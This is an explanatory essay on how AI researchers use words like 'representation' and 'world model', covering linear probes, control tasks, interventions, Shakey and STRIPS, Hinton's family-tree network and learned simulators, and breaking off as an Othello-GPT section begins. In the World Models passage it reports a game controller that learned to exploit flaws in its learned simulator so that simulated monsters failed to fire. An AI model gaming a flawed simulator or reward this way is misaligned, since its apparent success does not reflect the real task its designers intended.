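# Why AI systems are described as having representations and world models

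## Neural networks, probes and three meanings of representation

In research on artificial intelligence, sentences such as "the model represents the board" describe what a neural network contains after training. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers describe its insides with words such as "representation", "world model", "knowledge" and "reasoning", which come largely from the study of minds and from an older kind of AI whose programmers built such structures by hand. In a neural network, any such structures are produced by training, and researchers have to find them by measurement.

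When a network has learned to continue lists of moves from a board game without ever seeing a board, saying that it "represents" the position of the pieces can mean three things. The first is that the network's internal activity varies with the position, so an observer who knew the activity could work out something about the position. The second is that a simple calculation could extract the position from that activity. The third is that the network uses this record of the position to compute its next move, so altering the record would change the move. Each claim needs different evidence, and readers cannot tell from the word "represents" alone which one a paper has tested.

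### Networks, activations and probes

A network's units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the units compute are called activations, and they change from input to input. Researchers treat a layer's activations as a single list of numbers, called a vector. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines a vector with 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta.

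Language models learn by next-token prediction, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains for non-specialists. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. Most current models are transformers, in which attention lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. Although this procedure specifies nothing about nouns, cities or game boards, the trained network may still represent them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. The inference fails because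 the training objective doesn't fully describe how the trained model works.

To look for a property inside a network, researchers train a probe. Take grammatical number. A researcher collects some thousands of sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, runs the sentences through the finished network and records the vector h at one chosen layer. The network's own weights stay frozen. The probe is a second, far smaller model. If it is linear, it computes

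w · h + b

which means that it multiplies each activation by a number of its own, sums the products and adds a constant. It predicts "plural" when the total is above zero. Training the probe means choosing w and b so that the predictions match the labels. The researcher then scores it on held-out sentences that played no part in this training. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, guessing gets 50%, so a score of 95% would mean that the layer carries information about number, and that the pattern holds for new sentences.

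The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the procedure a reading in information theory: training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and a property z,

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h).

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If the property splits the inputs into two equal groups, H(z) is one bit, and activations that fully determine the property carry that whole bit.

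### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. It uses "internal state" for any measured activity inside a system, whether or not that activity counts as a representation.

On the information level, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. For example, a hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents excitement. Computer scientists often talk this way, and it lets them study a layer's mathematical properties without first settling what a representation is. But almost everything counts as a representation in this sense. Mutual information is symmetrical, so causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. It also stays vague what a state represents. A cell in the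 visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture, all at once.

This level cannot account for error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the wearer's visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the wearer's visual states depend on the object's position just as regularly as anyone else's do, so an account based only on dependence cannot classify them as mistaken. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a related point about the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, on which a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing is the same as carrying information in that sense, false representation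 is impossible by definition.

At the usable level, information should also bear on the system's goals and be in a format that some plausible reader could extract. Linear decodability is the usual proxy for the second requirement. The output of the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complicated decoder could extract it; later areas of the visual system make it linearly readable. The layers in between cannot add information about the input, but they can make more of it usable. This level also allows for error. If the job of a brain area is to detect faces, then responding to an electrical outlet as if it were a face is a mistake, whereas on the information level the same activity would correctly represent "face or outlet". But the researcher assumes what the job is and picks the decoder. A state may also meet every requirement on this level without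 having any effect on the rest of the system.

On the used level, a state counts as a representation only if it affects what the system does. Neuroscientists say that a certain area of a monkey's brain represents motion partly because interfering with that area changes the monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. At this level, a researcher can trace an actual error to the state that caused it, but may still find it hard to say what that state represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum mediates its snapping at prey, yet they still debate whether the activity there stands for food or for small moving objects. The used level also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as a phrase in a foreign language that someone has memorised by sound and does not yet understand.

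Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they think about representations on and which they publish on. Some visitors thought on the used level but published on the usable level, or thought on the usable level but published on the information level. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers sometimes mean more by "representation" than their experiments could support.

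### A worked example

An invented network shows how much the levels can differ. Its input is a string of two letters, each a or b, and it outputs the first letter. The four possible strings (aa, ab, ba, bb) are equally likely. Its first layer has two activations, x and y. The activation x is 1 if the first letter is b and 0 if it is a, and y encodes the second letter in the same way. The property of interest is whether the two letters differ.

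Together, x and y determine whether the two letters in a string differ, so the first layer carries the full one bit of information about this. In the informational sense, the layer represents the difference. However, a linear probe cannot reliably detect it. Strings with different letters sit at the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), those with matching letters sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs. The best linear probe classifies three of the four strings correctly.

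Two layers later, the network has kept x and computed a new activation d, which is 1 when the letters differ and 0 when they match. A probe that predicts "different" whenever d − 0.5 is above zero is now right every time. The amount of information is still one bit, but its format has changed, which makes it readable by the linear standard.

The output layer then computes

score = 4x + 0d − 2

and reports "b" if the score is positive. For the string ab, x is 0 and d is 1, the score is −2, and the network correctly answers "a". Set d to 0 by hand and the score is still −2. Set x to 1 instead and the score becomes +2, so the answer flips to "b". The same holds for the other strings: changing d never changes anything. On the used level this network does not represent the difference between its letters, although a study that stopped at the probe would report an accuracy of 100%.

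### What a high probe score leaves open

Real networks do carry such by-products. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied, but a probe could still tell past from present in the resulting networks about 80% of the time. In one design it scored 82.8%, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed text. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors used to start training. With random starting vectors, the score for that design fell to about 63%, still well above guessing. They also built an artificial task in which only the first letters of two strings mattered, and found that the network encoded the presence of the letter c, which they had scattered at random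 through half of the strings.

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, with a set of 45 tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random tag, so "cat" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe did slightly better on the real tags, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as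 well on the random tags.

Sometimes a probe can find the information in a network that hasn't been trained. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with random weights, running on ELMo's trained word vectors. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a network that designs molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network can generate promising molecules, so training changed something that these probes did not detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends repeating each analysis on the same network with randomised weights. If the result is just as strong there, it is not evidence of anything the network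 learned.

Researchers can train a probe on random labels to check how much the probe can learn on its own, and they can probe a network with random weights to check how much the network's training contributes to the result. Neither control shows whether the network's later layers use the information the probe found.

### What an intervention adds

In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state partway through a run, lets the remaining layers carry on and compares the output. The simplest kind removes something. If a probe reads a property along the direction w, then

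h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

takes away the part of the activations that lies along w, and the probe has nothing left to read. Researchers then train a fresh probe and repeat the step, since other directions may hold the same information. Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2021. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task. For comparison they removed the same number of directions at random, because almost any damage to a network's activations may hurt its performance.

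Another kind of intervention, patching, copies activations from one run into another. It lets researchers predict a specific change in the output rather than just worse performance. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural, then patching in those from a sentence with a plural subject should produce a plural verb and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares probes and interventions on a task simple enough that the relevant variables are known in advance. The transformers had to close nested brackets of many kinds in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking the single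 attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. Further tests indicated, however, that the attention step uses the decoded directions when it locates the matching bracket. The models were also tiny, with two layers each.

Similar gaps appear in full-sized language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the probe's direction down into smaller components, or features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The size of the gap depends on the model. In *Linear Representations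 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and intervention, while in Qwen3 14B the researchers could decode a relation between concepts but could only weakly steer the model's words with the directions they had found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite kind of gap in image models that count objects, where patching some middle-layer states changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

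An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The probe may have found a poor direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* uses the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B as a test case because earlier work had already found a direction there that controls the model's answer. If a new probe can read the year but its direction can't be used to steer the answer, the problem is the probe. The network may also have several pathways that are each sufficient, so that the others compensate when a researcher disables one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this redundancy makes successful interventions hard to interpret too, since several incompatible accounts of a mechanism can fit the same results.

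### The capacity for error

Many philosophers require more than causal influence for a state to count as a representation. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must use that information in a way that suits the feature. These conditions still leave open how a representation can be wrong. If flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do so too, then the state tracks "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The standard solution is to say that the state's function is to respond to flies, because evolution selected it for that. Training can give states in a neural network functions in a similar way.

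The philosopher Harding turned these ideas into a test for language models in 2023, with the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attach an experiment to each. For information, a probe must succeed. For use, removing the information must make the network worse at its task. For misrepresentation, patching in the state that goes with a property must make the network more likely to treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent," they write. In the two-letter network, x passes all three experiments and d passes only the first.

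Patching shows that a researcher can make a state go wrong, but Millière and Buckner argue that one needs a theory of the state's function to establish what would make it correct. With such a theory, naturally occurring errors can also provide evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the state at that moment, and shifting the state towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is reason to think that the model had misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake.

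Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop misrepresentation from the list. Yetman shares the worry that machine learning researchers apply the word "representation" to anything between input and output, and proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions do not require accuracy. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on the highways, and a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, so the correctness of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. This is a good objection to inferring a network's errors directly from its internal states.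 It is a weaker objection to requiring a standard of correctness, because anyone who calls the map wrong about the side streets is already applying one.

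## How the words passed from symbolic programs to learned networks

Symbolic AI consists of programs that apply explicit rules to human-readable symbols. Programmers wrote the representations in these systems themselves, so they did not need probes to find them. One example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972.

### Shakey's list of statements

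The robot Shakey carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and drove around a few rooms containing boxes and wedges. A separate computer did its planning and communicated with it by radio. The project's first report, from 1966, already used the word "representation". It specified that the robot's environment should be large, and concluded that the team would therefore need "efficient internal representations of the world". *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints this passage along with the technical reports on the finished system.

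The first version of the robot had two world models, a map-like grid and a set of logical statements. The version of 1971 used only the statements. They were written in predicate calculus, a formal language in which the name of a property or relation comes first and the things it applies to follow in brackets. The model covered doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself, with entries such as these:

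- theta(robot 90)
- inroom(o1 r2)
- shape(o1 rectangular)
- joinsrooms(d1 r1 r2)
- doorstatus(d1 open)

The robot's model recorded, for example, that the robot's bearing was 90 degrees, that object 1 was rectangular and in room 2, and that door 1 joined rooms 1 and 2 and was open. It could also hold general truths, such as that an object in one place is not in another, and incomplete information, such as that a box is in one of two rooms. An experimenter at a teletype could enter "FETCH" with the pattern (INROOM $ R1) to list everything recorded as being in room 1. The command "REPLACE" swapped an old statement for a new one when, say, somebody opened a door.

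These statements could be wrong. If someone carried object 1 into another room while the camera was pointing elsewhere, inroom(o1 r2) would be false, and it was clear why because the programmers had defined what "inroom" meant. The robot could also bump into something partway through a movement and never reach its destination, and the model had separate entries for the uncertainty in the robot's position and bearing. To make errors less likely, the team painted the objects plain red, grey or white, arranged the lighting to remove shadows and chose floor tiles without visible markings.

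### Planning by rewriting the model

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* while they were still building it. For each action the robot can take, STRIPS needs a precondition that must follow from the current world model before the action can be used, a delete list of statements that the action makes unreliable, and an add list of statements that it makes true.

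In their worked example, the robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at place k and C anywhere except c. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the starting model is

ATR(a), AT(B,b), AT(C,c),

where ATR gives the robot's place and AT gives an object's. Two actions are available. To go from x to y, the robot must be at x; the action deletes ATR(x) and adds ATR(y). To push an object from x to y, both the robot and the object must be at x, and the action replaces both of their positions. STRIPS finds a plan with three steps:

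| Action | Deleted | Added | World model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(a,c) | ATR(a) | ATR(c) | ATR(c), AT(B,b), AT(C,c) |
| push(C,c,b) | ATR(c), AT(C,c) | ATR(b), AT(C,b) | ATR(b), AT(B,b), AT(C,b) |
| push(B,b,k) | ATR(b), AT(B,b) | ATR(k), AT(B,k) | ATR(k), AT(B,k), AT(C,b) |

STRIPS finds these steps by working backward from the statements it still needs to prove the goal. A theorem prover first tries to derive the goal from the current statements. When it fails, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to identify statements that would help, then looks for an action whose add list would supply them. The precondition of that action becomes a new goal. Pushing C requires the robot to be where C is, so the plan has to begin with goto(a,c). STRIPS leaves C's destination open at first and fills in b only when the next push requires the robot to be there.

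The final model does not contain the statement that C is not at c. The theorem prover has to derive it from AT(C,b), the rule that an object in one place is not in another, and the fact that b and c are different places. This is a small example of what symbolic AI called reasoning, in which a program produces a new statement from old ones by a rule of inference and anyone can check each step.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green used theorem proving for everything, including working out the results of actions. It needed extra axioms for whatever an action did not change, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The difficulty of specifying everything that does not change is called the frame problem. STRIPS avoids much of it by the convention that a statement stays in the model unless the delete list removes it. A statement derived from others must also be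 removed when those others change. For example, the statement that two boxes are next to each other must be removed when one of them moves, so STRIPS stores it with the two positions it depends on.

STRIPS tried out actions on the model while the robot stayed still, and separate routines later turned the wheels. In Shakey, "world model" therefore covered both a description of the rooms' current state and the means of working out how an action would change it. Some researchers now use the term for the description, and others use it for the means of prediction.

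### Symbol systems and knowledge bases

Nilsson and Fikes chose predicate calculus mainly because programs for finding proofs in it already existed. Other researchers made larger claims for symbols. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, a summary of work at MIT from the early 1970s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert held that thinking itself is based on symbolic descriptions, which represent knowledge about facts, processes and problem-solving.

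Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this view into an explicit hypothesis in a lecture published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures (expressions) and makes new expressions from old ones. Their hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The hypothesis implies that a suitably programmed computer can be intelligent and that human thinking must be symbol manipulation too.

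Newell and Simon also explained that an expression designates, or stands for, an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. This comes close to the "used" level that Baker and colleagues describe. By this standard, Shakey's entry for a door designates the door because the robot's route depends on it. But the hypothesis has little content unless the symbols have identifiable meanings and can be combined, as "dog" and "tail" can. If any pattern of ones and zeros counted as a symbol, every digital computer would be a symbol system, even one running a neural network.

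"Knowledge" got its most concrete meaning from expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, suggested diagnoses and treatments for bacterial infections. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. Several hundred such rules made up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, started from a question such as which organism was present, looked for rules that could answer it, and then tried to establish whether their conditions held. Researchers later removed the medical rules and used the remaining engine, called EMYCIN, to build expert systems in other fields.

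In symbolic programs, a knowledge base was a separate file. People could count its entries, print them, remove them, or correct them one line at a time. The 2019 paper *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* borrowed the term for language models.

### McDermott's renaming test

The risk of readable symbols is that the reader may supply most of their meaning. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked his colleagues' habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped it would have, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what they were supposed to show, and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding.

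He applied the same test to data. Some programs stored concepts in a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, in which HAPPINESS might have an "is-a" link to STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* proposes replacing all the suggestive names, because the HAPPINESS node is empty too.

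Shakey does better on this test than the HAPPINESS node. If someone replaced every name in its world model with a meaningless label, and made the same replacements in all the programs that use the model, STRIPS would produce the same plans, because it only checks whether symbols match. A visitor could no longer read the model, but could notice that one entry changed whenever the robot turned and work out that it recorded the robot's bearing. The sensors and motors connect the entry to something outside the program, and renaming doesn't change that connection. The HAPPINESS node was connected only to other nodes, whose names also reflected what programmers hoped they would represent.

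Melanie Mitchell revived the complaint in 2021 for words such as "understand" and "reason" in descriptions of current systems, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post about the term. The post also quotes Phil Agre, a former AI researcher, who gave a harsher diagnosis in 1997. Agre thought that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", meaning words like "planning", "choosing" and "reasoning". In his account, a new technique often brought a new word of this kind into the field. The technique's inventors defined the word formally and saw the question of whether the system was really planning or choosing as an annoying irrelevance.

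Agre did not accuse anyone of conscious deception. He thought the vagueness made methods seem more widely applicable than they were and made it hard for designers to imagine alternatives to their existing techniques. The STRIPS report defined exactly what a world model was, so nobody who read it could be misled about the program. But someone who heard only that the robot had a model of its world could easily imagine much more than a list of statements about doors and boxes.

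### What Brooks gave up

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building robots without world models. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he joked that representation had become a central topic only because it provided "an interface between otherwise isolated modules and conference papers". The traditional robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned with the model and then acted. Brooks thought the world was its own best model, so the robot should keep sensing the world directly.

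Brooks's robots consisted of many small machines that linked sensors to motors. The machines could send signals to each other and block or override each other's signals, but they had no shared memory. Brooks added the machines in layers. In a robot called Allen, the first layer prevented collisions, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. The robot seemed to pursue goals, although no part of it contained a list of goals or a plan.

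Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, reviews Brooks's papers and finds his rejection of representations less radical than it sounds. Brooks described each sonar echo in Allen as representing a repulsive force. Another robot, Toto, built up a graph of its surroundings as it moved, and Brooks said that it had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. Elsewhere he allowed partial models of the world and rejected only explicit representations that a central program manipulates. Müller concludes that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation as such.

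Müller goes further and argues that traditional AI had no representations to give up either. A club in Australia has a "Weather Rock" hanging from a tree, with a sign saying that when the rock is wet, it is raining. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way. Müller thinks the same is true of the symbols in a conventional program. The number 20 in a computer's memory looks like a representation to us and the setting of a few logic gates does not, but how they look to us makes no difference to the machine.

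This second argument assumes that a representation must have its function for the system itself, independently of any user, and neither robot meets that standard. Both meet Newell and Simon's weaker requirement, since Shakey's list of doors and Allen's sonar signals guide the robots' behaviour. The robots differ in their architecture. Shakey's planner and theorem prover both used one explicit model, while Allen had no such model.

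Müller, citing a standard textbook, reports three limits of this architecture. The robots failed when they had to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, giving them a new task was difficult, and their behavior was hard to understand once many simple machines interacted. Commercial robots usually kept a reactive bottom layer and put other kinds of software on top. But the dispute showed that a machine could respond sensibly to its surroundings without containing anything that looked like a description of them, and that people might then disagree about whether it represented anything.

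### The family-tree network

By the time Brooks was writing, neural network researchers were already using "representation" for patterns that networks learned in training. In many earlier networks, the researcher chose which pattern of activity would stand for which concept, much as Shakey's programmers chose their predicates. These networks could generalise well, but only because the researcher had given similar patterns to similar concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, set out to have training produce the patterns instead.

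The network had to learn two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same structure. All the information in the trees can be written as triples of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". There were 12 relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, and 104 possible questions, each made up of a person and a relationship. Colin has two aunts, so the network had to activate both in response to "Colin has-aunt".

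The input layer had 24 units for the first person, one for each name, and 12 for the relationship. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the unit for Colin and the unit for "has-aunt". Every pair of names was equally different, so the input did not encode that Colin was English, or young, or more like Charlotte than like Roberto. The person units fed into six hidden units, which are units between the input and the output, and the relationship units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 units, which fed into a layer of six, which fed into 24 output units, one for each person.

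Training used back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented in *Nature* in the same year. For each question, the procedure compares the activity y of every output unit with its correct value d, and measures the total error as

E = ½ Σ (y − d)².

It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how E would change if each weight were slightly larger, and changes the weight a little in the direction that reduces E. In its simplest form the change is

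Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w,

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases and went through all of them 1,500 times. Afterwards it answered every training question correctly.

Hinton tested the network on the four remaining cases and ran the whole experiment twice, with different random starting weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. The *Nature* paper reports only that the network generalised correctly to all four. The test was tiny, and networks of this kind did much worse when many triples were missing from the training set, but the result is still hard to explain by simple association. In training, the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers, so a method that relied on direct correlations between people and answers would have favoured those answers over the right one.

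### Reading the hidden units

Hinton drew the weights of the six hidden units that receive the person input to find out what they had learned. He drew positive weights as white rectangles and negative weights as black ones, with larger rectangles for larger weights. Drawing the weights works unusually well here because only one of the 24 input units for people is on at a time, so a hidden unit's total input from them is a single weight. A picture of its 24 weights therefore shows how it responds to every person.

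Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. Unit 2 encoded generation, and its activity was intermediate for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded a person's branch of the family. The input included neither generation nor branch. Hinton didn't say what the other three units encoded.

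None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which was surprising at first. Hinton's explanation is that the task never required it. The relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, and the sex of the person asked about makes no difference. One of the six relationship units, however, encoded only the sex of the answer. The hidden units thus encoded distinctions that helped answer these questions, which were not always the ones a person would have thought of first.

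Hinton could read exactly what information each unit carried from the weights, without a separate probe that might have learned the task by itself. There is also some indirect evidence that the network used this information. During training, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. But he did not switch unit 2 to a different generation and check whether the answers moved up or down the family tree. A modern probing study would be expected to include that kind of intervention.

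Hinton described each hidden unit by listing the people for whom it is active. Saying instead that activity in a certain unit means that a person is old would raise "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each unit divides the people into two sets, or into something fuzzier if it has intermediate levels of activity, and a good representation is one whose divisions make it easy to state the regularities of the domain. Listing the people amounts to following McDermott's advice, since a hidden unit starts out with a label like G0034 and the list is the evidence for giving it a better one.

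With learned networks, researchers began to work out what a program's internal parts stood for after training, instead of deciding it beforehand. In Shakey, a programmer decided that "inroom" would stand for being in a room, then wrote routines to keep the entries correct. In the family-tree network, training produced six units, and a person who examined them afterwards saw that one tracked generations. Hinton still chose in advance what the input and output units stood for, such as the input unit for Colin. Researchers could now introduce a wishful mnemonic at the end of an experiment, by giving a unit a name that covers more than the unit does.

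The words for inference and knowledge also passed to networks. Hinton used "micro-inference" for a step in which some features of the first person and the relationship determine a feature of the answer. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "has-husband", the husband is old too. The network takes this step through weights that make one unit's activity raise another's, without applying a written rule. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a network can be said to "know" the triples if it produces the third term when given the first two, putting the word in quotation marks. Unlike MYCIN's rules, this knowledge is defined entirely by what the network can do, and need not be stored in any particular place.

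Hinton saw that neural networks changed what a representation had to be. In a conventional program, the data can be in any convenient format because a separate procedure interprets them. A neural network has no separate interpreter, so its patterns of activity must themselves cause the right effects in the next layer. Such a network has no obvious counterpart to the split between knowledge base and inference engine.

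### Representation learning becomes a field

Rumelhart and colleagues also distinguished networks that learn representations from those that don't, and later researchers kept the distinction. They wrote in *Nature* that perceptrons, the simple networks of the 1950s and 1960s, "do not learn representations" because people had fixed by hand the connections to the units that detected features between input and output. In the new networks, neither the task nor the programmer specified what the units in the middle should do.

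By the early 2010s, "representation learning" had become the name of a field. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which first met in 2013 and is now one of the largest in machine learning. In the same year, Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent published the review *Representation Learning*, which described the field's aim as learning representations of data that make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors. This definition concerns how usable the information is, which is close to what a linear probe measures, and does not require that a person be able to say what any unit stands for.

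Static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, show the difference clearly. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues presented a fast way to compute these vectors at the 2013 conference and called them "word representations" in their paper's title. Hinton had worked out what his person units encoded, but Mikolov and colleagues did not have to do this for the several hundred numbers in each vector before using the term. A vector was a representation of a word because the procedure had produced it from data about that word and it was useful for further tasks.

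Shakey's programmers had chosen what their representations meant, and Hinton had worked out what his meant after training the network. Researchers could now call the output of any layer a representation of the input without doing either.

### World models from Craik to learned simulators

The idea behind "world model" is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arose. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates, but it need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and wheels, did not resemble the sea, but it combined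 several regular motions as the tides do, so people could use it to calculate tides in advance.

Craik's model has to have the right structure, and the organism has to be able to run it forward. Shakey's software met both requirements, using statements for the structure and STRIPS operators to run it forward. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, "model" came to refer mainly to something that can be run forward. A model there is anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, learned such a model from experience. After each real step, it updated its estimate of how good the action had been, updated the model, and then updated its estimates further using imaginary steps generated by the model. In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar arrangement, with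 one neural network to predict how the environment would respond and another to choose the actions.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the term popular again with *World Models* (2018). Their system had three parts. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short vector, of 32 numbers for a car-racing game. A second network took this vector and the player's action and predicted a range of possible next vectors. The third, a controller with only 867 adjustable numbers in the racing game, chose the next action. On 100 random tracks the full system scored 906 on average, where 900 counted as solving the game. A controller that received only the compressed frames, without the second network's internal state, averaged 632.

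In a second game, where the player has to dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the second network's predictions and then moved it to the real game. With fairly random predictions, the controller survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, well above the 750 needed. When they made the predictions almost deterministic, it survived 2,086 steps in the simulated game but 193 in the real one. It had learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing properly but had no such effect in the real game. A model in this sense can be wrong, and the error shows when the controller plays the real game.

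"Learned simulator" is a clearer name for such a system, because its designers train it to predict how an environment will change after an action. Companies now call much larger versions "world models." Google DeepMind, for example, uses the term for Genie 3 (2025), which generates environments that a user can move around in. In all these cases, "world model" describes the job that the designers gave to all or part of the system, and people can test directly how well it does that job.

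When researchers say that a language model has a world model, they usually mean that some internal state corresponds in a simple way to the state of whatever produced the text, such as the positions of the pieces in a game whose moves the model has read. No part of the language model is designed to hold this information, and nobody gives it a board, a map or a room to keep track of. Such an internal state is closer to Shakey's list of statements than to Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator, but researchers have to discover that it exists and how to read it.

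## Othello-GPT: a board state found in a move predictor

The most cited example of such an internal state comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used it to test whether a network that only predicts sequences collects surface statistics or keeps track of whatever produces the sequences. Othello suits this test because researchers can work out the true board position after every move and compare it with the network's activations.

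### Why a list of moves hides the board

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

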